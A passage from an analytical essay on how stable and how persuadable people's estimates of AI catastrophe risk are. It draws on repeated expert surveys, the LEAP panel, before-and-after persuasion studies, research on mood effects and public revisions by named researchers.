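The order of the estimates completely reversed within each group, giving a rank correlation of −1 in both. Across all six people, the correlation on log-odds is 0.90, mostly because the sceptics remained sceptical. Their estimates are so far below those of the concerned participants that changes within each group barely affect the correlation.

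The size of the effect is easy to work out for the case where a person's first answer helps to predict the second only by revealing their group. The overall correlation is then

r = B / (B + W), with B = p(1 − p)D²

Here D is the distance between the two groups' averages, p is the share of people in one of the groups, and W is the variance within each group. For the 2023 project, p is 0.5 and D is about 2.4 on log-odds. If the standard deviation within each group is 0.7, so that a typical member's odds are about five times higher or lower than the group's centre, W is 0.49 and the correlation is 0.75. That is higher than the reliability of most single survey questions, even though people's positions within their groups are completely random in this calculation.

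For the 2022 tournament, the same spread gives a correlation of only about 0.28. AI experts and superforecasters differed by about 1.0 in log-odds, and AI experts made up a quarter of the people compared. The institute had recruited the 2023 participants because they disagreed, which guaranteed a large gap. The two projects could therefore produce very different correlations even if the individuals in them were equally steady.

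The remedy is to subtract each group's average before calculating the correlation, or to calculate it separately for each group. With 11 people in a group, the result is so imprecise that a measured correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.85.

A high overall correlation still shows that whatever separates the camps lasts, and Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of that to general habits of thought. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from what happened to other species when humans arrived. Differences like these, or in personality, could keep two groups apart for years while each person's exact figure varied a lot from month to month.

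### What happened when the short-range forecasts came due

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these outcomes with participants' 2022 forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. The table shows the average probability that each group gave to what happened.

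| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters had expected the Olympiad gold medal in 2035 and the experts in 2030. The experts were more accurate on AI but not on the other topics. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, for example, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds them about equally accurate overall. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

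The institute's account of the results doesn't show whether the people who were most wrong about AI raised their catastrophe estimates, because it compares accuracy with the estimates from 2022 and contains no newer ones. The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risk. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because scores based on 38 questions contain a lot of luck, which pulls any correlation towards zero.

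The superforecasters' own answers give some idea of how large a revision would have been reasonable. In the survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 and a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 if it arrived. Someone who held both views along with the 0.225% estimate for AI extinction would be putting the risk at about 0.11% if AGI doesn't arrive by 2070. If the surprises of 2025 persuaded this person that AGI by 2070 was 50% likely, their new estimate should be 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 0.11%, or about 0.55%.

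That would more than double the estimate but still leave it at less than a fifth of the AI experts' 3%. Even certainty that AGI will arrive by 2070 would raise it only to 1%, and the true limit may be lower because the survey question covered extinction from every cause. A superforecaster could therefore have been badly wrong about AI progress, fully corrected the mistake, and still disagreed with the experts nearly as much as before. To move further, they would have to change their mind about how dangerous AGI is, and an AI winning a maths medal is poor evidence of that danger.

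## What happens when the same experts are surveyed again

Participants in the 2022 tournament and the 2023 project argued for months. Ordinary surveys repeated with the same people a few months or years later show what happens to their answers without such debate, when they have only followed the news, done their own work and partly forgotten what they said.

### Researchers asked in 2016 and again in 2019

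*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) was the first study to survey the same AI researchers again. In late 2019 the team wrote to all 352 people who had answered AI Impacts' 2016 survey. Only 84 replied, and the team could match 49 of them to a usable earlier answer on the main question, which asked when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The group's date for a 50% chance of this moved from 2062 to 2076. A shift that large would arise by chance about one time in ten in a group this small, so it isn't statistically significant.

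The answer format mattered again. Of the 49, 27 supplied years and 22 supplied probabilities, and each person got the same format both times.

| Format | Question | Median in 2016 | Median in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied years (27 people) | Years until a 10% chance | 17 | 20 |
| | Years until a 50% chance | 47 | 40 |
| | Years until a 90% chance | 97 | 100 |
| Supplied probabilities (22 people) | Chance within 10 years | 2% | 1% |
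| | Chance within 20 years | 10% | 4% |
| | Chance within 40 years | 22% | 10% |

Someone whose view hadn't changed should have given slightly shorter times in 2019, because three years had passed. Among people who gave years, the estimates didn't shift in a consistent direction. People who gave probabilities roughly halved them, so the 14-year delay seems to come mostly from those 22 people.

Among the 27 people who supplied years, the mean time until a 90% chance fell from 11,315 years to 625, so at least one person's answer must have dropped by more than 10,000 years. An answer that remote probably means "almost never", and there is no reason to expect someone who means that to give the same number each time.

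### A retest correlation hidden in the standard errors

The 2019 survey also repeated the question in which respondents divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes of human-level AI, the worst being "extremely bad". This was the closest question to a catastrophe estimate that anyone had asked the same AI researchers twice. Zhang and colleagues did not publish a person-by-person comparison of the "extremely bad" answers or a retest correlation for any question.

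They did publish a summary of the 68 people who answered this question both times. It combines each person's five probabilities into one score, from −2 for certainty of an extremely bad outcome to +2 for certainty of an extremely good one. The average score looks perfectly stable. It was 0.478 in 2016 and changed by −0.006, with a standard error of 0.092.

The standard error of an average is the standard deviation of the individual values divided by the square root of the number of people. The average change had a standard error of 0.092 across 68 people, so individual changes had a standard deviation of 0.092 × √68, or about 0.76. Moving 19 percentage points from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", or 76 points from "on balance good" to "neutral", would change a person's score by that much. The 2016 average had a standard error of 0.086, which implies a standard deviation of 0.71 between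 people. So one researcher's answers three years apart differed by about as much as a typical researcher's answer differed from the group average.

This is enough to estimate the retest correlation. If the standard deviation across people, s, was the same in both years, the variance of the changes is 2s²(1 − r), where r is the correlation. Then r = 1 − 0.76² / (2 × 0.71²), or about 0.43. The calculation assumes that the published standard error accounts for the same people having answered both times. It almost certainly does, since treating the two sets of answers as unrelated would have given a standard error of about 0.12. With 68 people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6.

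So the group's average stayed where it was while many of its members changed rank within it, much like case B among the five invented people at the start. The correlation of 0.43 is lower than the 0.54 to 0.74 found over a gap twice as long for personality questionnaires, which ask many questions. If this single question has the usual reliability of about 0.7, the researchers' underlying views correlated at about 0.6, but two survey rounds aren't enough to confirm that.

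The score is also a poor measure of changes in the worst outcome. Someone who doubled "extremely bad" from 5% to 10%, and took the points from "on balance good", would lower their score by only 0.15. Most of the movement must come from people shifting weight among the milder outcomes, so their catastrophe estimates could have been much steadier or much less steady than 0.43 suggests. The answers that would settle this exist. There may also be a longer series, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI Impacts' 2022 survey also matched some respondents to their 2016 answers.

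### Fresh samples over seven years

Median estimates also look fairly stable across surveys of new samples. The median researcher put the probability of an "extremely bad" outcome at 5% in 2016, 2% in 2019 and 5% in 2023. The means varied more, at 7% in 2019, 14% in 2022 and 9% in 2023. Rounding could account for the median's dip in 2019, and none of these figures shows whether individuals changed their estimates.

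The other forecasts in these surveys changed a great deal, which makes the stability of the catastrophe estimates more interesting. In 2016, researchers gave a 50% chance that an AI would write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059. In 2019, a new sample of researchers put that date at 2034. The date for matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, moved 29 years earlier. Of the 18 milestones in both surveys, 13 moved earlier, even though Zhang and colleagues had set a stricter test by asking when someone would achieve the feat publicly rather than when it would be feasible.

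Yet the date for human-level AI went from 2058 to 2060. The researchers had apparently learned something about AI's progress in particular skills but barely changed their long-range forecast, possibly because they hadn't based it on the milestones. Zhang and colleagues tested whether people who expected human-level AI early also expected the milestones early, and found no significant correlation. Each person forecast only three milestones, so noise could have hidden a weak correlation, but a strong one should have shown up.

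By 2023 the long-range forecast for human-level AI had also moved earlier, to 2047, while the median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was back at its 2016 value. These results are compatible because respondents assume that human-level AI will arrive when they estimate that probability, so an earlier date affects their answer only if they think a faster arrival is more dangerous.

Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a later survey favour slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. A researcher could come to that view without changing their catastrophe estimate, for instance because they now think a slowdown is politically possible.

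### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, is a much larger attempt to survey the same people repeatedly. It began in June 2025, and the institute plans to run it for at least three years. In the first three waves, 339 experts took part: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

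Each monthly survey has five or six questions. The institute pays experts $2,000 for a full year and awards prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90. These people think about their answers longer than most survey respondents do, which should reduce noise.

Other features of the design affect how steady the panel's forecasts look. The number of experts who completed the survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second, and then by only 4%, so the people who remain are probably the more committed ones. Among the experts who answered the first wave, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, compared with 14% of those the institute had invited. The institute weights its group results to correct for this, but weighting can't account for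 how the forecasts of those who left would have changed. Panel members can also compare their forecasts with everyone else's once the results come out. Those far from the median may then move towards it in the next wave, which would look like a response to evidence about AI.

Murphy and colleagues report that "within-individual uncertainty" makes up 49% of the total variation in the experts' forecasts, and disagreement between experts the other 51%. Within-individual uncertainty is the width of the range each person gave on one day, for example 9% to 28% of work hours assisted by AI in 2030. It is different from occasion noise, because someone could give a very wide range and repeat it exactly a year later.

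### From summer 2025 to spring 2026

The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, was the first to repeat an earlier question. The question used the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8, of the century, such as electricity; level 9, of the millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10, of an epoch, such as the rise of humans. Panel members divided 100% probability among the levels that AI might reach by 2040, and the institute calculated each person's expected level. It could compare the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who had responded both times, as well as those of members of the public.

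| Average expected level for AI by 2040 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The Forecasting Research Institute also found that 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than a point, and 11% lowered it by more than a point. These are the only published data on how far individual panel members moved, and they seem like strong evidence of stability.

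However, a point is a lot on this scale. The average expert and the average member of the public differed by 0.68 in summer 2025, so a person could shift by that much and still count as not having moved. So could someone who went from 7.5, halfway between credit cards and electricity, to 8.4, almost halfway between electricity and agriculture.

How much stability the 74% shows depends on how much people differed to begin with, which the institute's summary doesn't include. If the changes follow a bell curve around zero, having 74% of them within one point implies a standard deviation of about 0.89 points. The formula used for the 2016 researchers then gives a retest correlation for each possible spread between people. The last column shows how many people would have stayed within a point if their two answers were unrelated.

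| Standard deviation between people | Retest correlation implied by 74% | Share within one point if answers were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 69% |
| 0.8 | 0.38 | 62% |
| 1.0 | 0.61 | 52% |
| 1.2 | 0.73 | 44% |

The published forecasts narrow down the correlation a little. On average, experts in the eighth wave gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9, 11% to level 10 and 30% to lower levels. This averaged forecast has a standard deviation of roughly 1.2, which reflects both disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty. The standard deviation from disagreement alone must be smaller, so the correlation is probably below 0.73. If disagreement accounts for about half the variance, as it does across the panel's other questions, the standard deviation between experts is a little over 0.8 and the correlation is about 0.4.

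That would be close to the 0.43 for the 2016 researchers, though the gap here was about nine months instead of more than three years. If people have a lasting view but report it noisily, the correlation should hardly fall as the gap grows. But both figures are rough reconstructions from different questions and people, so they can't support much of a conclusion. It is also unclear whether the 74% includes the public. It may well, because 15% raising their estimates and 11% lowering them fits the public's tiny average rise better than the larger rises of experts and superforecasters.

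The institute could measure this correlation directly, because it has each person's expected level in both waves. Ranking people in each wave and correlating the ranks would take minutes, and 264 people are enough to estimate a correlation of 0.5 to between about 0.40 and 0.59. Calculating it separately for experts and superforecasters would keep the gap between the groups from inflating the result. Murphy and colleagues announced that the panel would track changes "both in aggregate and within individuals", so the calculation fits their plan.

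The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%, so at least 15% of the experts must have changed their top choice, and more did if others moved the opposite way. The most common choice among superforecasters changed from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" in 2026.

### Was there a reason to move?

The panel had reason to change its estimates over these nine months, because there was new evidence about AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. Experts came closer but also underestimated it. They did so again while the eighth wave was still open. The median expert forecast that by the end of 2026 the best AI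 model would manage software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% success, and on 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

The superforecasters had the most to correct, and their average moved about twice as far as the experts'. The gap between the two groups fell from 0.36 to 0.17 without the kind of organised debate that had achieved little in 2022 and 2023. Seeing the experts' published forecasts may have helped, but new facts about AI probably did more, since recent progress is direct evidence of AI's overall impact.

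The public's forecasts had also been too slow, according to Todd, and their average barely moved. Either these people didn't hear the news, or they heard it and didn't connect it with a forecast for 2040. Careless answering is a less likely explanation for the public's lower forecasts. The institute matched 832 members of the public to their record on 24 earlier forecasting questions. On half of the 68 AI forecasts it compared, the answers of the more accurate and less accurate halves of this group were statistically indistinguishable. On the rest, the more accurate half sometimes gave higher answers and sometimes lower ones.

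A forecaster can also repeat a figure for different reasons. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, regularly updates its estimate of when AI will be able to take over coding at AI companies. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become only slightly earlier, although they had meanwhile added two new ways of estimating them, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one on revenue. LEAP asks for a written explanation with each forecast, so the institute could check whether panel members who repeated their number also gave the same reasons.

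### The catastrophe question has been asked once

Neither of these repeats concerned catastrophe directly. LEAP first included it in its ninth wave, in May and June 2026, under the slow and rapid scenarios described earlier. The experts' overall estimates, not tied to a scenario, were 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute was still quoting these figures as the experts' view in September 2026, and no second round seems to have appeared since. If the institute waits nine months again, it will repeat the question in about February or March 2027.

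The weekly AIRO forecasts continue in the meantime, but they can't replace the experts' second answers, because the AI models' first median forecast for 2050 was three times the experts'.

A second answer from the experts will be harder to interpret than the repeat on the Richter scale. When an estimate is around 0.3%, rounding can hide real change, and a count of people who "stayed within one point" would treat an estimate that rose fivefold, from 0.1% to 0.5%, as stable. The institute would have to compare log-odds instead of percentage points.

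It would also need a third round to separate noise from change, which a monthly panel could add at little extra cost. The institute could ask a random third of the experts again after one month, when little will have happened and most will have forgotten their exact figure, and ask all of them after nine and eighteen months. The one-month answers would give the first direct measurement of occasion noise in experts' catastrophe estimates, and the later rounds would show how much the estimates change beyond that noise.

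## How talks, news and mood move an estimate

Panel waves are months apart, so anything that happened in between could have changed a person's answer. Researchers can narrow this down by asking people just before and just after a single talk, article or event. The studies that did this for AI risk usually found that the average estimate rose by a few percentage points. In the two studies that counted how many people changed their answer, most did not. None of the studies asked again weeks later, so evidence on how long a rise lasts has to come from research on other topics.

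### One evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on artificial superintelligence by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The talk took about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then spent 35 minutes questioning Soares and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares had the audience fill in the same form before and after the event, and published the results as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

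About 180 people came, and Kestin and Soares could match both answers for 89 of them. Those 89 people's mean estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine raised their estimate, 54 kept it the same and 6 lowered it.

| Familiarity with the topic before the event | People | Went up | Stayed the same | Went down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
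| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |
| Everyone (including one person who had heard nothing) | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 points |

Newcomers and experts had arrived with similar estimates, so the difference between them arose during the event. Only two of the ten self-described experts moved, so the fall in their estimates could easily be due to chance. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to appreciate the counterarguments, such as the point that language models learn from human writing and may therefore understand human goals. Experts may also have heard everything in the talk before. People rated their earlier familiarity only after the talk, so someone shaken by it may have concluded that they had known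 very little, which would by itself produce some of this pattern.

Some of the changes must be noise. Suppose random changes go up as often as down, and the event itself lowered nobody's estimate. There would then be about six random rises to match the six falls, leaving 23 people, or about a quarter of the 89, whose estimates the event raised. The size of the changes is hard to judge because the form offered seven bins, and those in the middle were 20 points wide. Like rounding, such bins can hide a large change or exaggerate a small one.

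The audience chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, so the result may not apply to people who wouldn't have attended. The study had no control group that filled in the form twice without hearing the talk, so we don't know how much answers would have changed anyway. After an hour of discussion, people may feel that they ought to have been persuaded, and anonymous answers reduce that pressure but don't remove it. The speaker and the moderator wrote the study, so neither was a neutral observer.

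Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and people whose estimates rose tended to become more confident (a rank correlation of 0.29). Kestin and Soares take this as a sign of real changes of mind, but people who got caught up in a persuasive evening would feel more confident too.

### Articles, videos and headlines

*Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes a study by Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to make the public aware of such risks. Georgiadis asked 500 American and Dutch residents for the probability that AI will cause human extinction within a century, showed each of them one article or video about AI risk, and asked again. The mean rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. This was about the same increase in percentage points as at Harvard, but the odds rose by 63%, compared with 29% there, because the starting estimate was much lower.

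In April 2023, the group's follow-up study tested seven more items on 350 Americans, and the mean estimate rose by 4 to 11 points depending on the item. The group attributes much of the difference between items to trust in the outlet, but the largest rise and one of the two smallest both came from articles in *Time*. Yudkowsky's call to shut down AI development produced the largest rise, and a piece by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy produced the small one. For several items the median rose much less than the mean, so a few people must have raised their estimates a lot.

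Neither study had a control group, but the three experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) did. They involved 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group saw five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and the control group saw none. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause existential risks, rather than estimating a probability. The headlines about existential risk raised this rating by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one person in four moving up a point. On a ten-point scale, which the third experiment also used, the rise was 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

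Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave people longer texts. Most participants read neutral explanations of AI, but 97 read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risk and passed a reading test on them. Afterward, these 97 had a clearly worse view of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. It was unclear whether they agreed more or less with statements about humans losing control of AI, the closest item to a catastrophe estimate. This may be partly because the study used different statements before and after the reading, which adds noise.

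Experts' views seem harder to change, but the evidence is limited. Field also gave each of the 111 AI experts one of four readings. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a *Wired* article that didn't mention existential risk. Agreement with statements about catastrophic risk moved slightly towards concern, but the shift wasn't statistically significant. Field suggests that experts hold robust worldviews and may be defensive about them. A simpler explanation is the small sample, since only 87 experts got past the reading, or about 22 per text. If their answers before and after correlated at 0.7, a shift in the average would have to be about 0.4 points on the five-point scale to be significant. An effect as large as the one Hoes and Gilardi found in the public would probably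 not have been significant here.

### An argument about music

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll of around 500 Americans that gives the best idea of how much of this movement is noise. People stated the probability that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, and stated it again. Their estimates rose in 20% of cases, fell in 15% and stayed the same in 65%. For the real arguments, the average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points from a starting mean of 24%.

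One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It did about as well as several of the real arguments. Only two arguments did worse at raising estimates, and only two seemed more compelling to readers. Asking the people who read the dummy for a second estimate was close to a plain retest, although many will have remembered their first figure because only a few minutes had passed.

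Of the participants, 15% lowered their estimates. If random changes are equally common in both directions, about 15% also raised theirs by chance, and only about 5% raised theirs because of what they had read. Individual comments support this reading. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for persuasiveness and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

Small changes in the set-up mattered as much as the arguments. When AI Impacts listed counterarguments below each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. People who answered with a slider both raised and lowered their estimates more often than people who typed a number or pressed a button, probably because it is hard to hit the same point on a slider twice. The argument from expert opinion did worst. As a reader pointed out in a comment, this was because the argument gave 5% as an example of what experts believe,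 and most people started with a higher figure.

### How long the effect lasts

Otto mentions earlier research in which about half of the effect of such messages persisted. In *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a University of Waterloo thesis, people discussed legal kidney markets and free trade with a chatbot and reported their attitudes immediately and after 1, 7 and 18 weeks. Most of the change remained after a week. Voters who discussed the 2024 US presidential election with a chatbot kept only about a third of their shift for more than a month. The average estimate would settle at about 17% if half of Georgiadis's effect lasted, and at about 16% if a third did.

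The effects can't simply add up, either. Someone who started at 13.5% and read ten articles would be above 80% if each added 6.8 points and nothing faded. The public has read a lot about AI since 2022 without getting anywhere near that. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of people who say they are concerned about losing control of AI had stayed at around 60% in various polls. The Existential Risk Observatory asks people to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century. The share who named AI rose from 6.9% in December 2022 to 12.3% in April 2023, and a later round found 24%. More people now think of AI when they think of extinction, but those who already did haven't necessarily become more worried.

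Trippenbach and colleagues argue that messages about extinction fail because people avoid thinking about death. They tested messages on 1,063 people, and existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilising them, behind jobs and children. This is compatible with the rises in other studies, because people can give a higher probability without feeling moved to act.

### Before and after a disaster

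AI has not yet caused a disaster that the whole public has lived through, so the effect of a real event can only be studied with other hazards, of which nuclear power is the nearest match. The psychologists Vivianne Visschers and Michael Siegrist surveyed 790 Swiss residents about nuclear power five months before the Fukushima accident of March 2011 and again directly afterwards. After the accident, people saw more risk and less benefit in nuclear power and had less trust in those responsible for it. But people who had been more trusting than others before the accident mostly still were afterwards. Siegrist and Visschers surveyed 463 people a third time, half a year after the accident, and judged the average loss of acceptance to be moderate and people's attitudes to be quite stable.

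Perceived risk often falls again without any good news. Craig Trumbo and colleagues surveyed residents of the US Gulf Coast just after hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005, and resurveyed 201 of them two years later. No comparable storm had struck since, and their perceived risk had fallen. Two quiet years are weak evidence of how often major hurricanes occur, so forgetting or fading fear is a more likely cause of the drop than new evidence. William Burns, Ellen Peters and Paul Slovic surveyed a panel of more than 600 Americans seven times during the financial crisis, between September 2008 and October 2009. Perceived risk fell quickly at first and then levelled off.

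In November 2001, after the 11 September attacks, a team including Jennifer Lerner and Baruch Fischhoff asked a national sample of Americans to estimate the probability of being hurt in a terrorist attack within a year. On average, respondents put their own chance at 20.5% and the average American's at 47.8%, although the two figures should have been about equal in a representative sample. Even the lower figure would have meant nearly 60 million people hurt. A year later, respondents' judgements had changed without their realising it, and they remembered their earlier figures as closer to their current ones than they had been. Researchers therefore can't rely on people to report whether they have become more worried about AI, and need to ask for their estimates at both times.

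Perceived threat seems steadier in ordinary times. Bomm, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure and Correlates of Societal Threat Perceptions*, asked 685 Dutch people six times between December 2022 and December 2023 how threatened they felt by twelve issues. The Dutch government fell in that period and the country held an election, yet the average threat people felt stayed about the same for most issues. The exceptions were the war in Ukraine and Covid-19, which both came to seem less threatening. The test for stability only ruled out large changes in the averages, and individuals may have changed a good deal even where the averages did not.

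### Sad stories, fear and anger

A disaster gives people information, and it also frightens or saddens them. In 1983 the psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky showed that the feeling alone can raise estimates of danger. They had people read a newspaper-style report of one person's death, for example from leukaemia or in a fire, and then estimate how many people die each year from various causes. These readers gave higher numbers than people who had read nothing sad. Their estimates rose about equally for related and unrelated causes, though Johnson and Tversky had expected the largest increase for causes similar to the one in the story. A sad story in which nobody died had a similar effect, and a happy story lowered the estimates.

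Later studies found that the effect depends on the emotion. In 2000, David DeSteno and colleagues found that sad people overestimated the likelihood of sad events, while angry people overestimated the likelihood of events that make people angry. In 2001, Lerner and Dacher Keltner showed that fear and anger can have opposite effects on perceived risk. Frightened people feel uncertain and not in control, which makes dangers seem more likely. Angry people feel certain and in control, and they judged risks as optimistically as happy people did. This held both for people who were generally fearful or angry and for people who had just written about something that made them so.

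Lerner, Fischhoff and colleagues found the same pattern in their national survey in November 2001. They showed each respondent a news item about terrorism chosen to either frighten or anger them. Frightened respondents gave higher estimates of terrorism and other risks than angry ones. News about the same subject can therefore push estimates up or down depending on the emotion it provokes. A post that accuses AI companies of gambling with everyone's lives might raise a frightened reader's estimate and lower an angry one's.

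The effects are modest on average. Shannon Wake and colleagues (2020) combined 136 results from 9,544 people and found an average correlation of 0.22 between fear and caution, which included both higher estimates of risk and less risk-taking. That corresponds to about 5% of the variance (0.22² ≈ 0.05). Typically, about 30% of the variance in answers to a single survey question is noise, so passing fear could account for only a small part of that noise. Even 5% may be too high for passing moods, because the analysis included clinically anxious people, in whom the link was stronger.

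Some famous mood effects have also shrunk under closer study. In 1983, Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore reported that people telephoned on sunny days were more satisfied with their lives than those telephoned on rainy days. Thirty years later, Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless looked for this effect in data from over a million Americans and found no reliable sign of it. None of the mood experiments asked about human extinction. Mood may affect estimates of extinction more than estimates of house fires, about which people have at least some facts, but nobody seems to have tested that.

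### Telling news from mood

Johnson and Tversky's result suggests a way to separate the effect of news from the effect of mood. News about AI should change estimates of AI catastrophe but not of unrelated dangers, while a mood should change both.

| What a researcher would measure | If news changed the estimate | If mood changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of AI catastrophe | Changes | Changes |
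| Estimates of unrelated dangers, such as earthquakes | Stay the same | Change in the same direction |
| AI's share of the total risk of catastrophe | Changes | Stays about the same |
| Estimate of AI catastrophe after a sad film about something else | Stays the same | Rises |
| Estimates a week later | Still changed, if the person remembers and accepts the news | Back to normal |

Suppose Ben raises his estimate of AI catastrophe from 5% to 10% after reading an article, a rise of 0.32 on the base-10 log-odds scale. If his estimate for a catastrophic earthquake stays at 10%, he probably learned something about AI from the article. If his earthquake estimate also rises by 0.32, to 19%, he is probably just gloomier. If it rises by 0.1 on the same scale, about a third of the change in his AI estimate could be mood.

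Pandemics and nuclear war are poor comparisons for AI catastrophe because someone who reads that AI can help design pathogens has good reason to worry more about pandemics too. Earthquakes and asteroids are better, though people may resist changing their estimates when they know the historical record. Researchers should also ask about good outcomes, because someone who starts using larger numbers for everything would raise the probability of those too, while a gloomy person should lower it.

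Existing studies only partly test whether mood moves these estimates. In Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment, headlines about existential risk raised the perceived capability of AI to cause existential risks by 0.28 and immediate harms by 0.18. A bad mood could explain the increase for immediate harms, but so could the sensible inference that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity can also do lesser damage. In the third experiment, the effect on immediate harms was smaller and not significant after correction.

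The Existential Risk Observatory's ranking question is a better test of whether news or mood moves an estimate, because general gloom shouldn't change AI's position among other dangers. On average, 40% of Georgiadis's participants ranked AI higher after the article or video, or named it for the first time. This suggests the news moved them, although they may also have ranked or named AI because it was fresh in their minds.

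Bomm and colleagues tested whether worries about the twelve threats in their Dutch survey reflect one underlying sensitivity to threat, as they would appear to on any given day if a strong general mood were shaping them. They found no single factor, only loose pairs of worries, such as inflation with energy costs and climate change with nitrogen pollution. Their main analysis averages three waves, which removes most passing moods, but the same pairs also appeared in single waves, where mood would still show. The survey didn't include AI.

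None of the AI studies above recorded people's mood along with their catastrophe estimates, and there may be no study that has followed both in the same people. The closest is Hoes and Gilardi's second experiment, which included a question about feelings towards AI. Such feelings differ from mood, because someone can be cheerful and still dislike AI.

An experiment could test news and mood together by having a quarter of the participants read an article about AI risk, a quarter watch a sad film unrelated to AI, a quarter do both, and a quarter do neither. If the film's effect were as large as the average that Wake and colleagues found, about 80 people per group would be enough to detect it. If the effect were less than half as large, the experiment would need about 400 per group.

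A diary study could show whether people's estimates vary with their everyday moods. If 100 people reported their mood and their estimates for AI and a few other dangers every day for two weeks, the 1,400 entries would be enough to detect a correlation as weak as 0.1 between a person's mood and their estimates. The main difficulty would be that people remember their earlier answers. The researchers could ask about different dangers on different days, so that nobody answers the AI question often enough to memorize their figure.

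## What people who revise their figure in public show

Most people learn that someone's estimate has changed from that person's own post or interview. These announcements often include reasons, which a survey median doesn't include. The table has two statements from each of four people. One is Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety, and recently joined OpenAI's board. Another is a forum author who published one figure in 2025 and a much higher one in 2026.

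| Person | Date | Outcome | Horizon | Figure | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Carlsmith | 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | about 5% | Multiplied the probabilities of a chain of premises |
| | 2022 | Same | By 2070 | more than 10% | Thought the first figure too low |
| Paul Christiano | April 2023 | AI takeover | No date | 22% | Best guess, with little idea how hard the problem is |
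| | November 2026 | AI takeover | One year | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | AI's results in mathematics and faster progress at Anthropic |
| Geoffrey Hinton | June 2024 | AI catastrophe | No date | 10–20% | Own impression of over 50%, lowered for other people's views |
| | August 2026 | AI catastrophe | No date | 10–20% | "Gut feeling" |
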